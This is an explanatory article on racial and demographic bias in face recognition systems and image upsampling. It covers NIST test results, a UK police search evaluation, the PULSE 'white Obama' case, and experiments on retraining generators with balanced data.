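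Phillips and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2011). They combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one system and five from East Asian countries into another. At the low false match rates that security applications need, the Western system was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian system on East Asian ones. In a second test, across the whole range of false match rates, both systems were more accurate on white faces, but the gap was much larger for the Western system. The developers' location therefore explained part of the difference in accuracy, but not all of it.

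However, NIST did not see the training data, so a developer's country is only a proxy for it. Chinese companies may also have tested mainly on East Asian faces and kept the designs that worked best on them, which could produce the same reversal even if their training data were no different. Only some of the Chinese algorithms showed the reversal, so location alone does not guarantee it. Patrick Grother, who led the study, still called the results "an encouraging sign" for more diverse training data.

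The reversal is also evidence about only one group. It makes scarce training data a more plausible explanation for high false match rates on African faces but does not test that explanation.

### Searching a large gallery

Unlocking a phone takes a one-to-one comparison. Police and border agencies also run one-to-many searches, which compare a photo with a whole gallery of stored photos. A small false match rate then matters much more, because every person in the gallery is another opportunity for an error. NIST gives the usual model for someone who is not in the gallery:

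chance of at least one false hit = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If comparisons are independent, the chance that a search wrongly matches someone who is not in the gallery to at least one person in it is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison and N is the number of people in the gallery. With 100,000 people and a false match rate of one in a million, the chance is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 10%. For a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, it is 1 − 0.99999^100,000, or about 63%.

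False matches mostly occur between people of the same group, so a group's risk of false hits also depends on how many of its members are in the gallery. In NIST's example, a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men, and women never match men. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery then produces a false hit about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man. If the gallery held only 2,000 women, the rate for women would be about 2%. A group therefore gets fewer false hits when it is scarce in the gallery, though scarcity in the training data may have the opposite effect.

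Some search algorithms do not follow this model, and may instead adjust each score based on the other scores in the search or use an index to avoid comparing the photo with every entry. With some of them, the chance of a false hit stays about the same as the gallery grows. In the 2019 tests, several developers, including the French company Idemia, submitted search algorithms with no detectable gap in false hits between groups. NIST noted that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. But if a developer removes a gap by adjusting scores, its absence is weak evidence about the training data.

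The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to face recognition errors as of March 2026. It also reports that regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using the technology in its stores, partly because false hits were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

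### NIST's recent results

Face recognition has become very accurate overall. By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to NIST's one-to-one tests. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one of them placed no higher than 112th but still missed only about 1% of same-person pairs of border photos at a false match rate of one in a million.

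Large gaps between demographic groups remain. NIST's slides from December 2025 include results for one algorithm at a threshold meant to give an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The photos were high quality, and each comparison paired two people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

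NIST's current search tests use a gallery of about 350,000 people, divided into women and men born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. In one example, searches for East Asian women produced false hits about 200 times as often as searches for East European women, partly because the gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women. Dividing each group's rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery, as NIST suggests for algorithms that follow the standard model, reduces the ratio to about 60. In another example, no group's false hit rate was more than three times that of East European women.

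Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic gaps persisted in the one-to-one results of September 2026, although the top-ranked algorithms had changed. An algorithm's fairness ranking can also depend on the measure used. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, describes research in which the testing company Fime and academic partners concluded that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

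NIST has become more willing to name a cause for gaps in false match rates. Its demographics page says these gaps can arise when a group is under-represented in the training data. The December slides say they occur because developers do not train algorithms on diverse data or to equalize false match rates. Neither document includes an experiment that separates these two causes. A developer could have plenty of photos from every group and still produce a large gap by optimizing only for overall accuracy.

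### The UK police database

British police use face recognition to compare photos of unknown suspects with the custody photos in the Police National Database. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 252,798 such searches in 2024. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the search software, made by the German company Cognitec.

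The laboratory used photos of 401 people, whom the Metropolitan Police had recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Some photos followed the police standard for mugshots, while others were selfies or snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The gallery contained about 180,000 photos, roughly 30,000 from each of the six groups in the table below, so the number of gallery photos per group cannot explain the gaps.

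When the laboratory applied no threshold and took the best match, the software found the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Gaps between demographic groups appeared once it applied a threshold. A correct hit here means the search returned the right person among its top two matches, and a false hit means it returned a match for a person who was not in the gallery.

| Group | Correct hits at threshold 0.9 | False hits at threshold 0.8 | False hits at threshold 0.7 |
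|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false hits for every group, which closed the gap in false hits between groups. But the software then missed more people, and a new gap appeared because it missed Black people most often.

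The results do not fit a simple pattern of the software performing badly on every scarce group. Asian people had the most correct hits as well as many false ones, which would be expected if their similarity scores were generally higher. Black women had far more false hits than Black men, so a general shortage of Black faces in the training data would not fully explain the results. Black women might have been especially scarce, but the test cannot show whether they were. The figures for Black women are also imprecise, because only 60 took part. Their actual rate of false hits at 0.8 could plausibly be from 5% to 15%.

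The absence of false hits at 0.9 in the test does not mean there would be none in the real database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that this database holds more than 19 million custody photos, about a hundred times as many as the test gallery. If the software follows the standard model, false hits would be much more common in a database of that size.

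In these searches, a false hit mainly harms the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect, so the laboratory also examined who appeared as the top false match. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of these people were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match the mix of people whom police arrest, the shares were 9% and 29%. The mix of searches can therefore affect these shares more than the software's own bias does. Black women were still overrepresented, because they made up only about 1% of those arrested, while white men made up 69%. The real database presumably contains far fewer Black women than white men, which would reduce this disparity.

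Wilding and Boffey report that police forces successfully lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The gaps in the table may not apply to Cognitec's newer products. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says the police version, 5.5, dates from 2020 and the company has since reached version 5.9.

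### Undisclosed training data

Most vendors do not disclose which faces they train on, so outside researchers cannot plot a group's error rate against its share of the training data, as Rolf and colleagues did for the models they trained themselves. They also cannot check whether a group with a high false match rate was scarce in the training data. Disclosure alone would not show how much the training data affects error rates, because vendors' algorithms also differ.

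NIST tested the algorithms as developers submitted them, without retraining any. It also did not relate errors to skin tone or other facial features, partly because software that estimates skin tone may itself be less accurate for some demographic groups. Its results therefore cannot separate the effect of a group's share of the training data from the effect of how the group's members look in photos.

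Developers' incentives may also explain the gaps. Grother and colleagues point out that a developer who enters NIST's tests mainly wants to reduce false non-matches across all groups combined. A company that trains and selects its algorithms for that purpose may pay little attention to unequal false match rates, whatever faces its training data contains.

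## The PULSE upsampler and the white Obama portrait

PULSE, the program behind the white Obama portrait, is easier to examine than most commercial face recognition systems because its developers published the code and the neural network it uses was trained on a public collection of photos. PULSE uses that network without fine-tuning, so no later training stage could have corrected a skew in the pretraining data or added a new one.

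### Why upsampling has no single right answer

A computer usually shrinks a photo by replacing each patch of pixels with a weighted average. Shrinking an image from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 32 × 32 leaves one pixel for every 1,024 in the original. Very different patches can have the same average, so a mid-gray pixel might come from an evenly gray surface or from fine black and white stripes. For each color channel, the small image provides 1,024 equations for more than a million unknowns, so a vast number of detailed images shrink to the same small one. Most of them would look like static, but many would be realistic faces.

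Skin tone can be ambiguous too. A pixel's brightness depends roughly on the amount of light falling on the skin times the fraction the skin reflects, so skin that reflects 30% of the light looks as bright in a photo as skin that reflects 60% of light half as strong. The small image may contain other clues, such as face shape or background brightness, but these are rarely enough to determine skin tone.

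Earlier upsampling programs mostly learned from pairs of small and large photos by minimizing the average squared difference between the output's pixels and the original's. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best output by this measure is a blurry average of all the realistic images that fit the input. Its method instead aims to find any one realistic face that matches the input when shrunk. By that standard, an output can be correct even if it looks nothing like the person in the photo.

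### How PULSE finds a face

PULSE gets its faces from StyleGAN, which Nvidia researchers trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photos from Flickr. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. During training, one network generated images while a second learned to tell them from real photos, and the first learned to make images that the second classified as real. The finished generator turns a list of 512 numbers, called a latent vector, into a face, and small changes to the vector change the face slightly.

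Given a small photo, PULSE searches for a suitable vector:

1. It picks a starting vector at random, and StyleGAN generates the corresponding face.
2. It shrinks that face to the size of the input and measures how much the two differ.
3. It calculates which small change to the vector would reduce the difference fastest, makes the change and generates a new face.
4. It repeats the comparison and adjustment, 100 times in the developers' experiments, which took about five seconds per image.
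5. It returns the resulting face if the remaining difference is small enough, and otherwise reports that it found no match.

The measure of difference is the downscaling loss:

loss = ‖DS(G(z)) − I‖ᵖ

Here z is the latent vector, G(z) is the face that StyleGAN generates from it, DS is the shrinking operation and I is the input. The expression adds up the differences between corresponding pixels, each raised to the power p. The formula includes neither the original photo nor the race of the person in it.

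PULSE must also avoid vectors that produce distorted faces. StyleGAN works reliably only on vectors like those it received in training, whose 512 numbers behave like independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero. The squared length of such a vector averages 512 and varies little, so nearly all lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius √512, or about 22.6. Some earlier search methods penalized improbable vectors, which pulled the search towards the center of the sphere, where training vectors almost never fall. PULSE instead keeps the search on the surface.

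Menon and colleagues found that adjusting a single vector rarely produced a good match. PULSE therefore adjusts a separate vector for each of StyleGAN's 18 layers, which normally all receive the same one. To keep the faces realistic, it adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared angles between every pair of these vectors. The separate vectors let PULSE produce a somewhat wider range of faces than StyleGAN would on its own.

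The developers first tested PULSE on celebrity photos from CelebA HQ. Forty people rated image quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and PULSE averaged 3.60, compared with 2.92 for the best rival method and 3.74 for real photos. The raters judged how good the images looked, so a convincing face of the wrong race could still have received a high score.

### The Obama portrait

On June 19, 2020, an online demo of PULSE called Face Depixelizer appeared on Twitter. The next day, a user posted a pixelated but recognizable photo of Barack Obama beside the demo's output, which The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020) describes as a face with white skin, blue eyes and brown hair. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine learning engineer, ran the code on his own computer with photos of himself and of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and the resulting faces also looked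 white.

Ness told Vice that the Obama example was so striking because people could still recognize him in the pixelated photo. They could because they remembered his face, whereas PULSE had only the pixels and what StyleGAN had learned about faces in general. Denis Malimonov, who made the demo, said that the program could only guess at a person's appearance because the lost detail could not be restored. The loss of detail explains why the output was not Obama, but it does not explain why the generated faces were so often white.

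The developers soon acknowledged that PULSE produced white faces much more often than faces of people of color. They told The Register they had missed the problem because about 90% of the people in their test photos were white. Sachit Menon, who is Indian, said PULSE sometimes worked on him but often made him white. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) traces later research on fairness in upsampling to what it calls the "White Obama" problem.

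### The developers' tests

Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper and considered several possible causes. One was that PULSE restricted its search to a sphere in StyleGAN's latent space, which might have excluded people of color if StyleGAN had placed them in sparsely populated parts of that space. The team ran PULSE with spheres of different radii and saw no apparent effect.

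In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues later examined truncation, a common technique that improves image quality by moving latent vectors towards their average. When they applied it strongly to a newer version of StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, the share of Black faces among the generated images fell from 4% to zero. The result shows that limiting the search to part of a latent space can remove a scarce group, although truncation differs from changing the radius of PULSE's sphere.

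Another possible cause was that StyleGAN could generate many suitable faces of people of color, but PULSE's search kept missing them. If so, restarting the search from enough random points should eventually have found them. The developers tried this and again saw no apparent effect. They gave no figures for either test, so it is hard to know how large an effect they could have missed.

Menon and colleagues also considered whether matches were harder to find for people of color. Their original code returned a face even if the search had failed, so some of the white faces might have been poor matches that PULSE should have rejected. To check, they sampled 100 photos from each group in FairFace, a dataset with roughly equal numbers of images in seven racial categories. They shrank the photos by a factor of 64 and ran PULSE five times on each. The table gives the success rates they reported.

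| Group | How often PULSE found a match |
|---|---|
| Black | 79.2% |
| White | 83.4% |
| East Asian | 87.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 87.0% |
| Indian | 87.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 87.4% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 90.2% |

White faces had the second-lowest success rate, though they should have had the highest if scarcity in the training data made matches harder to find. With only 100 photos per group, the difference of about 4 percentage points between Black and white faces could easily be due to chance, but the 11-point difference between Black and Latino faces is less likely to be. The developers concluded that failed searches were not the main cause of the bias.

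PULSE succeeded in this test if it found any face that matched the input when shrunk, even if it turned a photo of a Black woman into a white man. The success rate also depends on the settings. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) reports that PULSE found no match for 7,908 of 30,000 celebrity photos (26%), even with twice the usual number of search steps. The inputs were 32 × 32 pixels, and images with more pixels are harder to match.

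PULSE's developers used FairFace only to test the existing program. They did not retrain it or measure how often race stayed the same, but some press accounts misreported the test. *Image Resolution in Black and White*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, said the developers had trained their system on a more diverse dataset and that its "accuracy with respect to race" then ranged from 79% to 90%. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* wrongly said that PULSE itself had been trained on FFHQ, when only StyleGAN had.

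### The faces StyleGAN generates

The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself. Menon and colleagues cited *Analyzing Demographic Bias in Artificially Generated Facial Pictures* (2020), in which Salminen, Jung and colleagues generated 10,000 faces and found that 72.6% were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian.

Suppose, in a simplified example with only Black and white faces, that a Black face is three times as likely as a white one to produce a particular small image when scaled down. StyleGAN generates about 7.2 white faces for every Black one, so among its faces that match the image, white faces would outnumber Black faces by 7.2 to 3, or about 71% to 29%. The generator's imbalance would outweigh the evidence in the image, which favors a Black face.

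The result would still depend on how the program chose among the matches. It would return a white face 71% of the time if it picked a match at random, and every time if it always picked the more probable group. PULSE does neither, because the face it finds depends on where the search starts and which route it takes. The example gives a reason to expect white faces, but we can't use it to predict how often PULSE will produce them.

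Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, measured how often PULSE changed a person's apparent race. They generated faces from each group with StyleGAN2, a newer version of StyleGAN also trained on FFHQ, shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels and ran PULSE on them. According to an automatic classifier, PULSE changed the race of 76.4% of Black faces, 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of white faces. This is much stronger evidence of bias than a few photos of celebrities, though the test faces were artificial and the classifier may have made errors.

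The Black faces in this test came from a generator trained on FFHQ, so the dataset contains enough Black faces for a generator to learn to produce them, at least with the methods Tan and colleagues used to find the right latent vectors. PULSE's usual failure to return a Black face does not mean that the training data had none.

How often PULSE preserves a feature seems to depend on how clearly the feature shows in the small input image, as well as how common it is in the training data. PULSE removed glasses from 89.8% of the faces that had them, although glasses were less scarce in FFHQ than Asian faces by Tan and colleagues' measure of imbalance. Thin frames probably leave little trace in a 32 × 32 image, so PULSE can match the image without them.

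### The dispute over the cause

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to the Obama image by tweeting that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that PULSE made everyone look white because FFHQ contained mainly photos of white people. He argued that exactly the same system, trained on photos from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

FFHQ's make-up partly supports this claim. When Maluleke and colleagues had people label 1,000 of its photos, 69% of the faces were labelled white, 4% Black and 27% neither. That is close to the 72.6% white share that Salminen and colleagues found among StyleGAN's outputs, although the two teams may have labelled race differently.

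The generator could also have made the imbalance worse. In Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, Fabian Offert relays a suggestion by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau and Tom White that the cause was mode collapse, in which a GAN fails to reproduce some of the variety in its training data. Tan and colleagues later found that StyleGAN2's faces were slightly more imbalanced than FFHQ, while Maluleke and colleagues found that the shares of Black and white faces in a related version's output did not differ significantly from those in the photos. In both studies, most of the imbalance was already in the photos.

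Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, thought PULSE's search method was to blame. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that he used the same StyleGAN model with a different search and got more non-white faces from the same pixelated photo of Obama. He said that just starting from different random points gave more varied results, and that millions of faces might fit the photo equally well.

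Klingemann's faces show that the generator could produce non-white matches for this photo, so the training data did not make a white Obama inevitable. But Menon and colleagues had seen no effect when they tried many starting points, and Offert considered Klingemann's results only marginally better. Klingemann's and Menon's findings may be compatible, because Klingemann showed only a handful of faces from one photo and also changed other parts of the search. His results are also too few to show how often his method would preserve race across many people.

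Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, objected to LeCun's framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias", she wrote. She referred him to a tutorial she had recently given with Emily Denton. According to VentureBeat, she said in the tutorial that fairness is also about society and that engineers cannot ignore that. She worried that researchers who treat bias as a flaw in a dataset may overlook who builds a system, what they choose to build, and whom it could harm.

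The developers of PULSE chose a test set in which almost everyone was white, and told The Register that it was the standard choice in their field. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, told The Verge that failing to test the program on people of color was negligent and probably reflected a lack of diversity among the people who build such programs. Offert questioned why the researchers had used faces at all, since they could have demonstrated the method on other objects. A more balanced FFHQ might have prevented the white Obama portrait, but it would not have led anyone to test for such failures.

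LeCun replied that he had never meant that data was the only cause of bias. In a thread quoted by Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient, he listed feature design, model architecture, training objective and deployment as other possible causes, but maintained that in this case the bias clearly came from the data. He also asked for a less emotional discussion. Many researchers considered this request condescending towards an expert on the subject, while others defended him as arguing in good faith. Gebru ended the exchange.

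Much of the disagreement arose because people were answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why this program produced white faces, while Gebru was discussing why AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, so both could be right. LeCun and Klingemann disagreed more directly, but the data and the search method could each have contributed. Training the generator on more balanced data might have made non-white matches more common, and a different search might have found more of the ones that already existed.

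The Obama portrait cannot show how much each cause contributed, because it is a single output from one generator and one search method. Even a program that chose fairly among all the matching faces would sometimes turn a Black person white. Menon and colleagues tested more cases, but always with a generator trained on FFHQ, so their tests could not show what different training data would have changed. Separating the two causes requires retraining experiments like those Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran with pictures of cats and dogs in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*.

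Researchers would also need to decide what an unbiased result is. If a low-resolution photo fits both Black and white faces, the pixels alone do not determine how often the output should be white. One option is to match the racial makeup of the population that will use the program. Another is to make the program equally likely to preserve race for every group, which could require training data with a very different makeup.

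## Retraining upsampling models on skewed and balanced faces

Bayes' rule, which combines prior expectations with new evidence, predicts how an upsampling program's results should change when researchers retrain it on a different mix of images.

### The training mix as a prior

A generator's training mix acts as a prior, meaning the probability of each kind of face before the program looks at the input. Suppose 80% of a generator's faces belong to group A and 20% to group B, and a face from B is three times as likely as a face from A to produce a particular blurred input. The posterior, which is the probability of B once the input is taken into account, is:

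Pr(B | input) = (0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 43%

Group A is still more likely, so a program that always returns the likelier group will return B only if the image favors B by more than 4 to 1. A program that instead picks a face at random according to the posterior (posterior sampling) will return B 43% of the time.

If the generator produced both groups equally often, the probability of B would be 75%, so posterior sampling would return B three times out of four. The program that picks the more likely group would always return B, whereas before it never did.

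Jalal and colleagues tested PULSE with a StyleGAN2 generator trained on a set of photos that was 20% cats and 80% dogs. They shrank photos of 125 cats and 500 dogs to a single pixel each, which reveals almost nothing about the species. A program that always chose the likelier animal would get all 125 cats wrong and no dogs. One that randomly chose cats 20% of the time and dogs 80% of the time would get about 100 of each wrong. PULSE fell between the two, getting 113 cats and 58 dogs wrong. But when the generator had been trained on 80% cats, PULSE got every dog wrong and no cats.

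The researchers also trained a generator on equal numbers of cats and dogs. The table gives error rates for inputs of 8 × 8 pixels, which contain more information. Both methods used the same generators.

| Cats in training data | PULSE: cats turned into dogs | PULSE: dogs turned into cats | Posterior sampling: cats turned into dogs | Posterior sampling: dogs turned into cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
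| 20% | 81% | 2% | 56% | 12% |
| 50% | 32% | 36% | 24% | 29% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 98% | 14% | 75% |

This is strong evidence that the training mix can cause the kind of error seen in the white Obama portrait, since reversing the mix reversed the bias. It also suggests that the search method matters, because PULSE got many more of the scarce animals wrong than posterior sampling did with the same generator. But cats and dogs are easier to tell apart than racial categories, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to people.

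### Three definitions of a fair result

Jalal and colleagues proposed three criteria for deciding whether an upsampling program treats groups fairly. In the formulas, x* is the original image, y is the blurred input, x̂ is the program's output and c_i is group i.

- **Representation demographic parity (RDP):** Every group has the same chance of keeping its identity. Pr(x̂ ∈ c_i | x* ∈ c_i) is equal for all groups.
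- **Proportional representation (PR):** Each group is as common among the outputs as among the originals. Pr(x̂ ∈ c_i) = Pr(x* ∈ c_i) for every group.
- **Conditional proportional representation (CPR):** The same holds among people whose photos produce the same blurred input. Pr(x̂ ∈ c_i | y) = Pr(x* ∈ c_i | y) for every group and every input.

If the population in the earlier example is also 80% A and 20% B, CPR requires the program to return B for 43% of those inputs. Posterior sampling does this by design, as long as the generator's mix matches the population's. Jalal and colleagues prove that it is the only method that satisfies CPR for every way of dividing people into groups. It works without defining the groups, which is useful because people disagree about racial categories. Since its output is random, a user who gets a poor result can run it again.

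Posterior sampling also makes equal numbers of errors in both directions between any two groups. Given the blurred input, the original and the output are independent draws from the same distribution, so an A is exactly as likely to become a B as a B is to become an A. The error rates can still be very different. If 8 of 20 people in group B come out as A, then 8 of 80 people in group A come out as B, giving error rates of 40% for B and 10% for A. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that with two groups the minority always has the higher error rate.

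RDP would remove that difference, but it conflicts with PR whenever one group is a majority and cannot be perfectly distinguished from the others in the blurred images. Suppose a program assigns 90% of people in A and 90% of people in B to their correct group. Out of 80 people in A and 20 in B, it returns 72 + 2 = 74 faces from A. A is under-represented because, as the larger group, it loses more people to errors than it gains.

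RDP also depends on how people draw the groups. Suppose a program preserves the group of 90% of faces in each of three groups, white, South Asian and East Asian, and sometimes turns a South Asian face into an East Asian one. It satisfies RDP for these three groups. But if someone counts all Asian people as one group, those mistakes no longer count as errors, so more than 90% of Asian faces keep their group while white faces stay at 90%, and the program violates RDP. A program can satisfy RDP for both groupings only if it never confuses the two Asian groups.

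For fixed, non-overlapping groups, developers can achieve RDP by changing the prior and then using posterior sampling. With two groups, the prior should give each the same probability. In the example, however, the program will then return B for 75% of the inputs, although only 43% of the people who produce such inputs belong to B. Whether a balanced training set is fair therefore depends on which criterion one accepts and who will use the program.

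None of the three criteria measures how good the images are. Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024) point out in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* that a program could return the same picture of a dog for every dog and varied, realistic pictures for cats, and still satisfy RDP. They propose measuring the distance between the full range of a group's real images and the range of its reconstructions, and calling a program fair if that distance is equal for all groups. By this standard, even posterior sampling can be unfair. They also prove that if blurring makes two groups' images overlap more than the originals did, no program can reproduce both groups perfectly.

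### FairFace and UnfairFace

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on human faces in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*. They trained five methods on the roughly 87,000 training photos in FairFace, the racially balanced dataset that PULSE's developers had used only for testing. They then trained the same methods on UnfairFace, a subset of about 20,000 of these photos that imitates the racial mix of the celebrity dataset CelebA. More than 80% of the faces in UnfairFace are white and only 0.05%, or about ten photos, are Southeast Asian.

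One of the five methods was PULSE. Another, pixel2style2pixel (pSp), uses the same type of generator but trains a second network to convert a blurred photo directly into a latent vector, so it needs no search. Fair-pSp is a version of pSp that draws training examples more evenly from each group and penalizes outputs of the wrong apparent race. The other two, posterior sampling and DDRM, are designed to sample from the posterior. DDRM uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and generates a new image by starting with noise and removing it in steps. Posterior sampling uses a closely related model.

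The researchers shrank 1,400 faces, 200 from each of seven categories, to 16 × 16 pixels and used every method to enlarge the same images to 128 × 128. An automatic classifier then judged whether the apparent race had changed. The table's RDP and PR columns show how unevenly the errors and the outputs, respectively, are spread across the categories, where 0 is perfectly even. UFF stands for UnfairFace and FF for FairFace.

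| Method | Race errors, UFF | Race errors, FF | RDP, UFF | RDP, FF | PR, UFF | PR, FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| pSp | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Fair-pSp | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| DDRM | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.49 | 0.04 |

DDRM improved the most. It made the most race errors of any method when trained on UnfairFace, and about half as many when trained on FairFace. PULSE improved only slightly, and the small change for posterior sampling was not statistically significant. Methods trained on UnfairFace preserved race well for white faces and worst for Southeast Asian and Indian faces, the two smallest groups in that dataset. With FairFace, error rates were much closer across groups.

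Balanced data also helped more than the fairer training method. Ordinary pSp made fewer race errors when trained on FairFace (0.37) than fair-pSp did when trained on UnfairFace (0.46). Fair-pSp trained on FairFace worked best.

No method passed a statistical test of RDP or PR, even when trained on FairFace. A test with 1,400 outputs can detect fairly small deviations, so failing it does not necessarily mean that a method is far from meeting the criterion. When DDRM was trained on FairFace, every category's share of the outputs was within 6 percentage points of an equal share of 14%. When it was trained on UnfairFace, about 55% of its outputs belonged to one category.

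The researchers also tested the methods on inputs that contain almost no information about race. They averaged all the test faces in each category, shrank the seven averages to 4 × 4 pixels, and ran three of the methods 100 times on each, leaving out Pixel2style2pixel and fair-pSp because they always give the same output for the same input. After training on UnfairFace, most of the output faces were white, including nearly all of those from PULSE and DDRM. After training on FairFace, DDRM and posterior sampling produced nearly equal shares of every category except Black faces, which were still scarce.

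PULSE, by contrast, remained skewed even with a balanced generator, but toward different groups. It no longer produced any white faces, and almost all of its outputs were Southeast Asian or Latino. The skew presumably persisted because PULSE's search tends to end in certain parts of the latent space. This is the clearest evidence that more diverse training photos alone would not have made PULSE fair.

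### Problems with the comparison

FairFace is more than four times as large as UnfairFace, so the training sets differed in size as well as demographic mix. Because UnfairFace is a subset of FairFace, the models trained on FairFace saw at least as many white faces as those trained on UnfairFace, plus tens of thousands of faces from other groups. The experiment therefore shows what happens when developers add photos of underrepresented groups, but not what happens when they keep the total fixed and replace some white faces with faces from other groups. A balanced set of 20,000 photos would have separated the effect of size from the effect of mix.

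More training data alone is unlikely to explain the results. It might make a model more accurate in general, but it would not obviously shift the outputs on uninformative inputs from nearly all white to nearly even across races. The two StyleGAN2 generators that PULSE used also produced images of similar quality, scoring 5.89 for UnfairFace and 5.61 for FairFace (lower is better). But more data could still account for part of DDRM's large drop in race errors.

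The race classifier is a second weakness, since it is only about 71% accurate on FairFace photos. To limit this, Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested only on faces that the classifier had labelled correctly. It could still misjudge the outputs, especially the blurry ones that DDRM and posterior sampling tend to produce. *Gone With the Bits* found that classifiers' error rates on blurred images differ by skin color. Some of the remaining unfairness may therefore come from the classifier, as may some of the race errors, which were about 30% even for the best methods.

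The significance tests compare results across test faces, so they do not measure how much a method's results would vary if the researchers retrained it on the same photos.

It is also puzzling that posterior sampling changed so little, because Bayes' rule predicts that a different prior should change its outputs. A 16 × 16 image may contain enough information about race to outweigh the prior. This would fit the results on 4 × 4 images, where posterior sampling was much more sensitive to the training data. But DDRM received the same 16 × 16 images and was very sensitive to its training data. Both programs only approximate the true posterior, and the quality of the approximation may matter as much as the prior. Jalal and colleagues' results with cats and dogs are another reason not to assume that posterior sampling is generally robust to a skewed training set.

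### Newer work on diffusion models

Diffusion models have since become a leading way to restore faces, as Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in their report on an international face restoration competition. These models share PULSE's basic problem. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) explains that a diffusion model can add content that the input does not determine.

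*Gone With the Bits* studied a similar task, in which a neural network compresses a photo of a face into very little data and reconstructs it. All nine models tested showed racial bias. The diffusion models often lightened the skin of African faces, but the one GAN-based model did not. Scores on standard measures of image quality, which compare the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel, were almost identical across races and so did not reveal the bias. Training on a racially balanced dataset reduced the bias in some cases but not in others.

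Two other studies added faces from an underrepresented group to the training data. In *Data Bias Mitigation and Evaluation Framework for Diffusion-based Generative Face Models*, Yu, Betke and Bargal (2025) trained face-generating diffusion models with KenyanFaceHQ, a collection of high-quality photos of Black people. This significantly reduced racial and skin-tone bias without lowering image quality. *Addressing Racial Bias in AI-Driven Photo Restoration* reports a larger effect when using StyleGAN3, instead of a diffusion model, to restore damaged photos. Existing models altered African features in 72% of cases, compared with 18% for a model fine-tuned on 5,000 African heritage images. However, the fine-tuned model also had new components to preserve the shape of the face, so the added images may account for only part of the improvement.

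A diffusion model's prior depends on more than the training mix. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing only the image-generation settings can raise or lower a trained model's bias. The model's design may matter as well. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) compared a deeper and a shallower model trained on CelebA, starting both from the same random noise. In one case, the shallower model produced a blond man and the deeper model produced a man who was not blond. Blond men make up 0.9% of that dataset and other men about 41%. This is only an illustration from ten pairs of images, but it is consistent with a model exaggerating the imbalance in its data.

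A group's scarcity does not always predict how badly a generator will perform on it. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) trained face generators with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn about any one person in its training data. Stronger privacy disproportionately harmed some scarce groups, but some scarce attributes held up fairly well, and several common ones got much worse.

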